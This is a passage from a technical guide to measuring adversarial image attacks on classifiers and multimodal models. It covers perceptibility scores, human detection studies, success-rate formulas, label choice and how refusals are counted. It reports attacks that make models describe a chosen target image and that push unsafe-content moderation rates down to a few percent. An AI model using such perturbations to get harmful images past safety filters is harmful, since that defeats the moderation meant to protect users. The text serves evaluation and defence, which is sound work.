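| MDCSMEF | 81% | 0.933 | 0.214 | 7.1 |
| OPS | 96% | 0.879 | 0.293 | 6.8 |

At the same L∞ budget, LPIPS is more than twice as high for MDCSMI as for PGD, which confirms that L∞ is a poor measure of image quality. Which attack degrades images most also depends on the measure used. OPS has the worst score on MS-SSIM but the best on NIQE, while MDCSMI has the worst on LPIPS.

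An evaluator who reported only one measure could therefore make the same attack look subtle or obvious, depending on the measure. Attackers can also optimise an image to score well on a measure such as LPIPS, because LPIPS is a neural network. Dai and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that none of their measures matches human perception perfectly, but they ran no human study. An evaluator also can't tell from a score such as an LPIPS of 0.2 whether a person would notice the change.

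### Comparing attacks at equal visibility

At 16/255, PGD looks like the least visible attack in the table on both MS-SSIM and LPIPS, but it is also by far the weakest. Dai and colleagues argue that comparing attacks at one budget is misleading because a stronger attack could match PGD's success rate with a smaller budget.

They instead ran each attack at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted its success rate against each quality measure. An evaluator can use these plots to find which attack damages the image least at a given success rate, or which succeeds most often at a given level of damage. One attack "Pareto-dominates" another if it is less visible at the same success rate.

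When attacks are compared at the same success rate, PGD loses its advantage. The stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% success rate at much smaller budgets and scored better on the quality measures there. To reach a success rate of about 50%, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255, while MDCSMEF needed only 6/255.

The success rates in this comparison are averages over eight models, including the surrogate, a ResNet-50 classifier. If PGD always fooled the surrogate, it would average only about 22% on the other seven, while OPS would still average more than 95%. Including the surrogate therefore inflates the averages of weak attacks, but it doesn't explain why strong attacks do better.

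Dai and colleagues also developed an add-on, ST, that discourages an attack from pushing so many values to the limit. Adding it to MI-FGSM at 16/255 cut LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and left the success rate almost unchanged, at 44%. The largest change was still typically 16/255, so the L∞ norm would not reflect the improvement. The gain may be somewhat overstated because they chose ST's strength for each attack using the same 1,000 images they used to report the results.

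The same kind of comparison works for multimodal models. In Nie and colleagues' tests, O-Attack at 12/255 succeeded 67.3% of the time with an average change of 0.031. M-Attack at 16/255 made a slightly larger average change, 0.034, and succeeded 39.7% of the time. O-Attack is the stronger attack here, but average change is only a rough stand-in for visibility, and a human check would make the comparison more convincing.

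### Can people see a change of 16/255?

Zhao and colleagues ran two human studies. In one, participants saw 50 images in random order. M-Attack-V2 had altered 25 of them and the other 25 were untouched. Participants labelled each image "perturbed" or "clean", and the researchers averaged the results over ten groups of users:

| | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images labelled "perturbed" | 27.4% | 42% |
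| Untouched images wrongly labelled "perturbed" | 6.9% | 2% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images passed at 16/255, even though participants knew to look for changes. But participants could still see some of the changes. They flagged altered images 21 times as often as untouched ones at 16/255 and four times as often at 8/255, whereas they would have flagged both equally often if the changes had been invisible. In a typical set of 50 images at 16/255, a participant would have flagged about ten altered images and at most one untouched one.

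At least for this attack, "often overlooked" describes a 16/255 perturbation more accurately than "imperceptible", and even 8/255 is sometimes visible. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the description of the study doesn't give the number of people in each group or the size at which they viewed the images. People who weren't looking for changes would probably have noticed fewer of them.

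The other study compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The researchers told them that half the images were altered, although all were. Participants picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, 32% of M-Attack-V2's and 30% of M-Attack's.

These percentages must average 50% because every participant picked half the images. They are useful for ranking the attacks, but the 32% for M-Attack-V2 is not a detection rate, since the average would still have been 50% if all four attacks had been obvious.

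However, the ranking is informative because it doesn't follow the order of the perturbation norms. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, SSA-CWA changed the images slightly more than AnyAttack on average (0.060 against 0.054), yet participants picked AnyAttack's images much more often. Li and colleagues had described AnyAttack's changes as template-like and easy to notice. M-Attack-V2's average change was about a quarter larger than M-Attack's, but participants hardly distinguished between the two.

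Combining the study of untouched images with the budget tests gives a rough idea of how often M-Attack-V2 would both fool the model and escape a person's notice. The estimates below multiply the success rate by the share of altered images that participants missed:

| Victim | Fooled and unnoticed, 8/255 | Fooled and unnoticed, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 37% |
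| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 55% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71% | 58% |

If a suspicious person checks the images, doubling the budget helps an attacker little or not at all on most of these models, and on Grok 4.7 it leaves the attacker worse off. The calculation assumes that the images people notice are no more likely to fool the model than the ones they miss. If the most successful images are also the most conspicuous, the true figures are lower.

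### When no one inspects the image

Many systems process images without a person looking at them first. An attacker targeting one of these systems may not care about visible speckle, as long as the image still serves its purpose. A success rate measured at 4/255 or 8/255 could therefore seriously understate the risk.

Someone trying to get a violent picture past an automated moderation filter, for example, needs viewers to recognise the violence afterwards but may well tolerate a grainy picture. Nie and colleagues used O-Attack to alter images from UnsafeBench, a collection that includes violent, sexual, shocking and illegal content, and asked models whether each image was unsafe. GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe images fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

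Even 16/255 may be too small a budget for testing these systems. M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra rose steeply between 8/255 and 16/255, so a larger budget would probably raise it further. A person may look at the image later, for example after a complaint, but the model will already have acted on it.

The victim model might also detect that something is wrong with the image. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes identified suspicious areas in altered images and zoomed in on them. Its final answers still tended to follow the target image, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A developer could perhaps make better use of this detection by having the model flag the image for human review, and the visibility of the perturbation would then matter again.

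### What to measure and report

The evaluator should run the attack from scratch at each of several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32 out of 255, and plot success rate against budget separately for each victim. The images and scoring rule should stay the same at every budget, so that the evaluator can see which images fool a victim only when the budget is large.

An attack may not use its full perturbation budget, so this is worth checking. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at 16/255, M-Attack succeeded 46% of the time on Gemini 3.8 Flash with a step size of 0.25 and at least 86% of the time with a step size of 1 or more. They attribute the lower rate to small steps leaving part of the allowed range unexplored. Reporting the average change alongside the limit would help readers spot this problem.

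The report should give the size of the original photo, the size at which the attack altered it and the size of the submitted file. The evaluator should calculate both the norms and the perceptual measures from the file that the victim model received, because saving an image can round or compress its values. SSIM and LPIPS are a reasonable pair of perceptual measures, and their worst scores are as useful as their averages because a few conspicuous images can reveal an attack.

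For the human check, participants should see equal numbers of altered and untouched images without knowing which are which. The evaluator should report how often participants flagged each kind as altered, how many people took part and how large the images appeared on screen. If participants judge the same files that were given to the victim model, the evaluator can count how many fooled the model and went unnoticed instead of multiplying two averages.

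The part of the curve that matters most depends on how the system will be used. If people review the images, the main result should be the share of images that fooled the model and went unnoticed, at the budget where that share is largest. If nobody reviews them, the curve should extend to the budget at which the altered image is no longer useful to the attacker.

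## Defining success on a zero-shot classifier

A zero-shot classifier always picks a label from a fixed list, so checking a single answer is easy. The evaluator still has to decide whether a success means any wrong label or only the label the attacker chose, and how to treat images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. These decisions can change the success rate from 65% to 8% on the same set of answers.

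### The formulas

Suppose an evaluator tests N images on a victim classifier f. Image xᵢ has the true label yᵢ, and xᵢ′ is its altered version. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The simplest untargeted measure is the error rate on the altered images:

error rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ ]

This includes mistakes that the classifier would have made anyway. To leave them out, the evaluator counts only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack:

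success among initially correct images = Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ ] / Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

For a targeted attack, tᵢ is the label that the attacker wants:

targeted success = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ′) = tᵢ ]

Top-k success criteria use the k highest-ranked labels instead of only the first. A targeted attack succeeds at top-5 if the target label is among the first five, which is easier than getting it into first place. An untargeted attack succeeds at top-5 if it pushes the true label out of the first five, which is harder than pushing it out of first place.

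### A worked example

A classifier labels 700 of 1,000 images correctly. After the attack, it still labels 350 of those correctly and gets all the other images wrong. It gives 80 of the altered images the attacker's chosen label.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before the attack | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Error rate after the attack | 650 / 1,000 | 65% |
| Success among initially correct images | 350 / 700 | 50% |
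| Targeted success | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |

The attack caused only 35 points of the 65% error rate, since the classifier was already wrong on 30% of the images.

Huang and colleagues use the relative drop in accuracy, which here is (70 − 35) / 70, or 50%. This equals the success rate among initially correct images only because no image went from wrong to right. If the attack had also corrected 35 of the 300 wrong images, the relative drop would be 45%, while the success rate among initially correct images would still be 50%.

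In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) count only the images that fooled the surrogate and report what share of them also fooled the victim. One of their attacks, IR, scored 66.3% on the classifier VGG16 by this measure. IR fooled its surrogate with 92.8% of the images, so 61.6% of all the images fooled both models. This measure suits an attacker who tests each image on the surrogate and submits only the ones that fool it.

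### How clean errors inflate a rate

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 attacks using the plain error rate. One of the classifiers they attacked was adversarially trained, meaning that its developers had trained it on adversarial images to make it more robust. Under I-FGSM, a weak attack, this classifier's error rate was 39.7%, compared with only 7.5% for an ordinary ViT.

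The likely explanation is that the robust classifier already got almost 40% of the unaltered images wrong. Nearly all the targeted attacks scored 0.3% or less on it, which also suggests that it was hard to fool. If its clean error rate was 38%, I-FGSM succeeded on only about 3% of the initially correct images. The success rate of OPS, a much stronger attack, would drop from 60.9% to about 37% when counted the same way.

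### Why a chosen label is harder to reach

An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong description ends up closer to the image than the true one. A targeted attack succeeds if one chosen description ends up closest. If the target is wrong for the image, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted success rate can't exceed the error rate on the same answers.

Transfer widens the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates because two models may both misclassify an altered photo of a dog but assign it different wrong labels. An untargeted attack still succeeds in that case, but a targeted attack requires the victim to assign the same wrong label as the surrogate.

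Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) were the first to study targeted transfer, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Untargeted images transferred easily, but targeted images made with existing methods almost never produced the chosen label on another model. Attacking several surrogates at once made a large proportion of targeted images transfer.

Part of the remaining gap came from how researchers ran their tests. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021) pointed out in *On Success and Simplicity* that researchers usually stopped targeted attacks after a few optimisation iterations, before the attacks had converged. With more iterations, even simple attacks transferred surprisingly well.

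Wang and colleagues allowed 300 rounds for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones. The gap was still large for most attacks, as these results with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255 show:

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
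| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

On VGG-16, the four attacks have almost equal untargeted success rates, with L2T slightly behind. But L2T's targeted success rate is about three to four times as high as the others'. An evaluator therefore can't use untargeted results to predict which attack will best produce a chosen label.

The surrogate and victim don't need to share any labels. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) describes targeted attacks that transfer between classifiers with no classes in common. CLIP surrogates are even more flexible because an attacker can describe any target in text.

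### Easy and hard target labels

Some target labels are much easier to reach than others. For the dog photo in the earlier example, an attacker has to close a cosine similarity gap of 0.04 to reach "cat" but 0.09 to reach "car".

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, measured the effect of the target label on real classifiers. They used a CLIP surrogate to make universal perturbations, each of which is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. These are their average results for five target labels on ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 32/255:

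| Target label | Top-1 success | Top-5 success |
|---|---|---|
| Hen | 69.7% | 95.5% |
| Sombrero | 69.1% | 89.9% |
| Jeans | 67.0% | 87.1% |
| Amphibious vehicle | 64.4% | 88.5% |
| Labrador retriever | 23.0% | 63.4% |

The paper's main results are for "hen", the easiest of the five labels. Xu and colleagues probably didn't choose it for being easy, since they used class number 8 in every dataset. But the average top-1 rate over all five is 58.6%, 11 points lower than for "hen" alone.

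How hard a label is to target also depends on the victim model. With "road" as the target on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time on ViTs but only 14.6% on ResNets. Xu and colleagues suggest that classifiers recognise some classes by features, such as colours, that are hard to imitate with a perturbation.

For the main result, an evaluator can target a random wrong label for each image, so that it doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky choice. Separate tests with the surrogate's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked wrong labels would show how much the choice of target matters. Ranking labels with the surrogate rather than the victim keeps the test a pure transfer attack. Zhao, Liu and Larson included low-ranked targets as a worst case and warned that easy settings can make comparisons between attacks misleading.

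### How the class list changes the result

Near-duplicate classes make it easier for an untargeted attack to succeed. Suppose that, after an attack, a photo of a golden retriever has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with "Labrador retriever", 0.24 with "golden retriever" and 0.21 with "cat". If the class list includes both breeds, the attack has succeeded. If the evaluator replaces them with a single class, "dog", the same attack would probably count as a failure.

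For targeted attacks, near-duplicate labels have the opposite effect because they compete with the target label. Xu and colleagues mention "rooster", "partridge" and "limpkin" as competitors of "hen". On Swin transformers, with a budget of 16/255, "hen" was among the top five labels for 95.9% of altered images but came first for only 12.7%. So the attack moved almost every image close to the target, but a system that acts only on the first label would rarely have acted on "hen".

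Image search services have no fixed class list, so Xu and colleagues had to decide how close a result had to be to the target to count as a success. They submitted 100 altered images to each of four services. When they counted only results in the target category, the success rate was over 40% on every service. When they also counted similar categories, such as other birds, and objects that resembled the target, the rate ranged from 53% on Google to 84% on Baidu.

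Short label lists make accidental hits more likely. An attack that only made the classifier pick labels at random would hit a given target 10% of the time with ten classes and 0.1% with 1,000. The 8% targeted success rate in the worked example would therefore be unimpressive with ten classes but strong evidence of steering with 1,000. Top-5 success is almost meaningless with ten classes, since a random ranking would achieve it half the time.

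A short list of classes can also limit the untargeted success rate. X-Transfer, the attack by Huang and colleagues, adds the same perturbation to every image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it made one CLIP encoder label 87.6% of the images "ship". If it had done so for every image, the real ships would still have counted as correct, and accuracy would have been 10%. For a classifier with 90% clean accuracy, the relative drop would then be (90 − 10) / 90, or 88.9%.

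### How the wording changes the result

Radford and colleagues found that better templates raise clean accuracy, which is used to calculate the relative drop in accuracy. Suppose new templates raise a classifier's clean accuracy from 65% to 70%, but its accuracy under attack stays at 35%. The relative drop rises from 46% to 50%, so the attack looks stronger, even though the error rate under attack is still 65%.

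Changing the wording of the prompt template would probably change the accuracy under attack too, because it changes the text embeddings that the classifier compares with the image. An evaluator who tries several templates and reports only the one with the highest attack success rate will overstate the risk.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs to know the exact label names. They gave the attack reworded labels, such as "Jet-powered aircraft" for "Airplane", and its success rate fell by less than five points. Adding 1,000 irrelevant labels to the attacker's list made little difference. These tests changed only the attacker's information, so they don't show how rewording a zero-shot victim's own descriptions would affect the success rate.

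### Comparing two attacks that use CLIP

Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both made universal perturbations with CLIP surrogates, but they measured different things:

| | Huang and colleagues, untargeted | Huang and colleagues, targeted | Xu and colleagues, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Nine CLIP-type encoders | The same nine encoders | 23 supervised ImageNet classifiers, plus others for smaller datasets |
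| Measure of success | Drop in accuracy | Attacker's text is the closest description | Victim picks the target class |
| Denominator | Clean accuracy | All images | Altered test images |
| Budget | 12/255 | 12/255 | 32/255 |
| Result on ImageNet | 63.4% | 57.2% | 67.1% (top-5: 95.4%) |
| Range over datasets | 57.1–97.8% | 54.5–100% | 67.1–96.5% |

Only Huang and colleagues attacked zero-shot classifiers. Their untargeted success rate averaged 75.6% over eight datasets. The fairest comparison is with the earlier universal attacks they ran on the same encoders and datasets. The best of those attacks averaged 51.6%. The 75.6% is not comparable to a plain error rate, such as those of Wang and colleagues, because Huang and colleagues' formula adjusts for clean accuracy.

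Huang and colleagues' average targeted success rate was even higher, at 80.4%. A targeted rate can't exceed the untargeted rate when both come from the same answers, but they made separate perturbations for the two goals and, for the targeted test, added the attacker's text to the class list as an extra class.

An unusual sentence, such as one about a shark flying over a bridge, may be an easier target than an existing class with close competitors, such as "hen", because no ordinary class closely resembles it. The 80.4% is an average over ten target texts, so it doesn't depend on a single choice, but it applies only to targets that the evaluator adds to the list.

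Xu and colleagues needed a much larger budget to reach 67.1%, which is close to Huang and colleagues' ImageNet results. When Xu and colleagues reduced the budget to 16/255, which is still larger than 12/255, their average top-1 success rate fell from 69.7% to 30.4%, with each family of classifiers weighted equally.

Xu and colleagues' results are most useful for comparing attacks on the same victims. At a perturbation limit of 32/255, the strongest rival, CGNC, averaged 66.9% when its surrogate was trained on ImageNet, as the victims were, but only 28.2% with a CLIP surrogate. Xu and colleagues' 69.7% is therefore slightly better than the best rival result, but much better than what CGNC offers an attacker who has only CLIP.

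### A procedure for evaluators

Before the attack, the evaluator should fix the class list, the exact templates, the method of averaging over them and the target label for each image. The evaluator should try out alternatives on development images and victims. If the list contains near-duplicates, the evaluator should also decide in advance which classes to merge for a second, stricter untargeted score.

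The evaluator should then run the classifier on the unaltered images and save its ranked labels. After the attack, the evaluator can sort the images into four groups:

| | Correct after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 350 | 350 |
| **Wrong before** | 0 | 300 |

These are the counts from the worked example. Readers can use such a table to calculate the clean accuracy, the error rate, the success rate among initially correct images and the relative drop in accuracy. The main result for untargeted attacks should be the success rate among initially correct images, reported with the clean accuracy. Two classifiers may have very different sets of initially correct images, so a comparison between them should also include the success rate on images that both initially classified correctly.

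For targeted success, the null control is the share of unaltered images that already receive the target label. The evaluator should exclude images that belong to the target class and report how many of the others the classifier gave that label before the attack. If 10 of the 80 hits in the worked example already had the target label, the attack changed the label of 70 of the remaining 990 images to the target, a success rate of 7.1%.

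Xu and colleagues report null rates of 0.7–0.8% for "ship" on CIFAR-10 and 0.1–0.2% for "hen" on ImageNet. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images show ships, so they must have excluded those images from the count. Their attack's success rates are far higher, so accidental hits account for almost none of its successes.

A second control adds random noise with the same budget to each image. If the noise causes nearly as many errors as the attack, the classifier is fragile in general, and the surrogate contributed little. The evaluator should also plot targeted success against the number of optimisation rounds and keep optimising until the curve levels off on the development victims. Otherwise, a low success rate might only mean that the attack stopped too soon.

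## Defining success when the victim answers in words

A multimodal model can give any answer, so researchers have no fixed list of labels to check it against. They must choose which answers count as successes, and their criteria vary widely. According to *Seeing the Threat* (2025), many recent papers report high success rates without a consistent definition of success.

### Six events that count as success

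Suppose again that an attacker alters a photo of a harbour to resemble a child eating cake. Depending on the test, any of these could be a success:

| Event | What the evaluator asks | An answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong description | "Describe this image" | "A city street at night" |
| Description of the target image | "Describe this image" | "A child eating cake" |
| Wrong answer to a question | "How many boats are there?" | "None" |
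| Failed image-text match | "Does 'boats in a harbour' fit this image?" | "No" |
| Wrong safety verdict | "Is this image safe?" | "Unsafe" |
| Harmful compliance | A request the model should refuse | Usable instructions |

Any description of the target is also a wrong description of the harbour photo, but the other events don't imply one another in this way. If the photo shows one fisherman and the evaluator asks how many people there are, a model that recognizes only the child with the cake will still correctly answer "one".

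Success rates can differ widely depending on what counts as success. In *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Hu, Yu and colleagues report that attacks on image captioning succeeded 84.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 47.1% on Claude 3.5, with a budget of 8/255. Attacks intended to make the models misread text in an image succeeded only 31% and 24% of the time, respectively, even with twice the budget.

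There is no fixed exchange rate between events either. Nie and colleagues tested several attacks both on descriptions and on questions about images, using nearly the same six commercial models:

| Attack | Answers that describe the target | Relative drop in accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7% | 52% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 69.2% | 60% |
| O-Attack | 81.4% | 73% |

The attacks rank in the same order in both columns, but O-Attack is twice as successful as M-Attack at one task and only 1.4 times as successful at the other. Harmful compliance differs even more from these two tasks, since image jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer between models.

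### What the 22% on Google's Bard counted

Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Attack Bard*, published a rate that later papers still cite. They altered images so that Google's chatbot Bard would describe them wrongly, and they listed refusals separately:

| Attack on Bard | Success | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| Image embedding attack | 22% | 5% |
| Text description attack | 10% | 1% |

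The 22% is an untargeted rate, because the image embedding attack pushes an image's embedding away from the original's without aiming at any particular description. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the same objective for its own test on Bard and sorts the resulting errors into misdescription, blindness and refusal. If Dong and colleagues had counted refusals as successes too, their rate would have been 27%.

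Li and colleagues cite the 22% and compare the attack, SSA-CWA, with M-Attack, which tries to make the victim describe a chosen target. The 22% and M-Attack's 95% on GPT-4o are not comparable, because they count different events and come from different victims. An attack that only pushes the image away from the original will hit a chosen target only by luck, so a low targeted rate does not show that it fails at its own task.

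Researchers can also add a target when they reuse an attack. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2025) probably did this with its AttackBard baseline, which raised the similarity between UniDiffuser's answers and the target text from 41.7 to 52.2 on one measure. An untargeted attack would be unlikely to do that. If the baseline was targeted, it was a different attack from the one that scored 22% on Bard. Its perturbation budget was also smaller, at 8/255 compared with 16/255 on Bard. AttackBard's targeted success rate of 2.0% on LLaVA-7B therefore can't show that LLaVA is harder to fool than Bard was.

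An evaluator who uses an existing attack as a baseline should state what it was designed to achieve. Reporting both untargeted and targeted success for every attack would make the comparison fairer.

### Partial successes

Xie and colleagues had a language model score each answer as 1 if it described the target, 0.5 if it was unrelated to both the target and the original image, and 0 if it resembled the original. (The published scoring prompt defines full success as matching "the actual generated text", presumably a slip for the target text.) In one example, the original showed a rooster and the target was a horse-drawn trolley full of people. The victim's answer described a small bus on a street and scored 0.5.

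The formula for the attack success rate averages the targeted and untargeted rates, so two answers that describe something unrelated count as much as one that describes the target. If 10 of 100 answers describe the target and 30 describe something unrelated, the targeted rate is 10%, the untargeted rate is 40% and the average is 25%.

On LLaVA-7B, their attack has a "Target" rate of 14.5% and a "Fool" rate of 28.4%, which includes the full successes. They describe the Target rate as the rate from their formula. If so, only about 0.6% of the answers described the target, and half-credits for the other 27.8% account for nearly all of the 14.5%. The rest of the table fits this reading, since the Target rate is slightly over half the Fool rate in all ten results on LLaVA models. Publishing the number of answers with each score would have shown whether this reading is correct.

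The three-level scale also has no level for an answer that mixes the original with the target. *Omni-Attack* (2026), a later paper from Hu and colleagues' group, uses a stricter rule that covers this case. The victim describes the image in up to five sentences, and a judge model classifies the description as fitting the original category, the target category, both or neither. The attack counts as a success only if the description fits the target category alone.

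In one example, the attack altered a photo of a memorial plaque to resemble a freight car. The victim described a freight car covered in graffiti, but also a panel beside it with text about the history of a church. The researchers say earlier work would have counted this answer as a success, while their stricter rule rejects it. When they reran earlier attacks under this rule, the success rates were substantially lower than the published ones.

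Neither rule is right for every attacker. Someone who wants a model to report an object that isn't there may accept an answer that mentions both the original and the target, but someone who wants to hide a weapon needs the answer to leave it out. The prompt also matters, because a five-sentence description has more room to mention parts of the original than a 25-word caption does.

Answers that mix content from the original photo and the target seem to be common for at least some images. Nie and colleagues show 19 models' descriptions of a motorboat photo that O-Attack had altered to resemble sheep in a field. All 19 answers mention sheep, but 18 also mention a vehicle, and five include the name Yamaha, presumably from the boat. Gemini 3.1, for instance, described sheep inside a red Yamaha utility vehicle.

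Most of these answers would probably pass Nie and colleagues' own test, which mainly checks whether two descriptions have the same subject and doesn't penalise extra details unless they contradict the target. Many might also pass *Omni-Attack*'s test, because they mention a truck rather than a motorboat. Seed 2.0's answer, which puts the sheep in the cabin of a Yamaha speedboat, would count as "both" and fail.

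### Vague answers and reports of manipulation

Some answers describe hardly anything. Li and colleagues looked at failed attacks and counted how often the victim's answer was vague, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract":

| Victim | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 13% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 | 11% | 13% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 45% | 76% | 75% |

These figures are shares of the failures, not of all images. Suppose an attack reaches its target on 10 of 100 images, and 75% of the other 90 answers, about 68, are vague. An evaluator who counted the vague answers as successes would report a success rate of 78% instead of 10%.

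In a targeted test, a vague answer counts as a failed attack because it doesn't describe the target. In an untargeted test, the evaluator should check whether the answer still identifies the original subject. If the original image shows a harbour, "a blurry photo of a harbour" is still correct, but an answer of "an abstract pattern of colours" means the attack has at least made the model useless for that image. Answers that no longer identify the subject but are only vague are best counted separately, since a model that can't make out a picture poses a different risk from one that confidently describes the wrong thing.

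A victim's answer may also include a warning that the image has been altered. Among the 19 models that reported sheep, Qwen 3.5 also described the scene as digitally manipulated, and Seed 2.0 described the image as edited. The evaluator should score the description as usual and record the warning in a separate column. The attack could still fail in practice if the surrounding system acts on the warning.

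### Refusals and the denominator

A refusal is usually a failure for the attacker, but sometimes it is the goal. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), an attack succeeds if a safety filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, classifies a harmless image as unsafe. In Nie and colleagues' moderation test, by contrast, an attack succeeds if an unsafe image passes as safe. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged none of the unaltered images. With one attack at 8/255, it flagged 95.2% of the altered images when given the prompts used to make the attack, but only 56.3% with generic questions and 64.3% with realistic requests. The success rate for a text answer therefore depends on the prompts as well as the images.

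When a refusal isn't the goal, the evaluator still has to decide whether it belongs in the denominator. Suppose the evaluator sends 100 altered images to a victim and gets 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 refusals:

| Treatment of the refusals | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| Count them as successes | 60 / 100 | 60% |

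Leaving refusals out can make a worse attack look better. If a second attack gets 45 successes and no refusals, its rate is 45% under every rule. That is higher than the first attack's rate when refusals count as failures, but lower than the first attack's 50% when refusals are left out. The omitted images may also have something in common, such as showing people's faces, in which case the 50% applies only to images that the victim answers questions about.

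*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the 2021 paper with the same short title) divides successes by the number of "valid" queries, defined as those that return any non-empty response after a set number of retries. A written refusal therefore stays in the denominator as a failure, and the rate in the example would be 40%. It would be 50% only if the 20 queries had returned nothing. Readers can't tell from the word "valid" whether it excludes refusals or only empty responses, so an evaluator should define it and give the number of queries in each group.

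### Failed matches between image and caption

Ren and colleagues' test also mixes two possible causes of success. They altered an image and replaced one word of its caption, then asked the victim whether the two matched. They counted any response labelled "mismatch" as a success, whichever change caused it. Their attack, SimVLA, succeeded on 56.4% of pairs with GPT-5.4 and 45.2% with GPT-5.5.

If an attack also changes a word in the caption and the new word alters the caption's meaning, "mismatch" is the correct answer, and the victim may have interpreted the image correctly. The changed word could easily account for most of the attack's measured success. In a separate retrieval test on a CLIP model, changing only the text displaced 29.2% of the correct matches from first place, while a basic attack on only the image displaced 8.3%.

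On LLaVA-Mistral-7B, all four attacks that Ren and colleagues compared scored between 90% and 94%, while on Qwen2.5-VL-7B they scored between 51% and 71%. One possible explanation is that LLaVA rejects most pairs, altered or not, but Ren and colleagues do not report how often these multimodal models reject unaltered pairs.

Three controls would separate the causes: the original image with the original caption, the original image with the altered caption, and the altered image with the original caption. Only a comparison of the third with the first measures an attack on the image.

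### Wrong answers to questions

For their question-answering test, Nie and colleagues took 300 source images and 300 target images from VQA v2, a collection of photos with questions and human answers. They report soft accuracy, which in this dataset conventionally gives partial credit for an answer that only a few of the human annotators gave. The table shows the results before and after O-Attack:

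| Victim | Unaltered images | After O-Attack | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 21.9% | 47.7 | 69% |
| Claude 4.6 | 45.2% | 7.4% | 37.8 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 67.6% | 22.3% | 45.3 | 67% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 14.1% | 31.1 | 69% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.8% | 20.5% | 58.3 | 74% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% | 10.3% | 47.2 | 82% |
| Average | 60.7% | 16.1% | 44.6 | 73% |

The attack lowered the models' average accuracy by about 45 points, from 61% on unaltered images to 16.1%. Without the clean figures, a reader might blame the attack for all of the wrong answers, including those the models would have given anyway. Clean figures also help when comparing individual models. Claude 4.6 has by far the lowest accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was already low, and it lost fewer points than four of the other five models.

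A model that answers in full sentences may lose credit when the reference answer is a single word, so low accuracy on clean images doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognizes images poorly. The average exact-match score, which allows no partial credit, was lower both before the attack (50.3%) and after it (12.1%).

Even a perfect attack wouldn't reduce accuracy to zero, because some questions have the same answer for the source and target images. The evaluator can find this minimum accuracy by asking the victim the same questions about the real target images and scoring its answers against the source images' reference answers.

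*Omni-Attack* tests targeted attacks on harder questions. At 16/255, its examples against GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 include a model that counted two giraffes instead of one, another that mistook sadness for happiness and a third that named the wrong celebrity. These selected examples show that an attack can change a specific detail as well as the general subject, but they don't give a success rate. Many of the questions offer four options, so random guessing would match the attacker's choice a quarter of the time. The null control is how often the victim picks the attacker's option for the unaltered image.

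The attack worked less often on text, making GPT-4o misread it 38.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 19.5% of the time. These rates fell to 1.5% and 0% when the researchers spread the alteration over the whole image instead of concentrating it around the relevant words. They suggest that spreading it risks changing other information in the picture. An attack that works well on captions may therefore fail to make a model misread printed text, so a caption test would be little help in judging the risk to a system that reads receipts.

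### Deciding before the test

The evaluator should assign every type of response to a category before sending the first test image, using responses from development victims to find those that are hard to categorize. "Separate" responses stay in the denominator unless the table lists an exception, and the report should give the count for each type. The assignments below are for an attacker who wants the victim to misreport an image. If the attacker instead wants the victim to block the image, refusals count as successes.

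| Response | Untargeted test | Targeted test |
|---|---|---|
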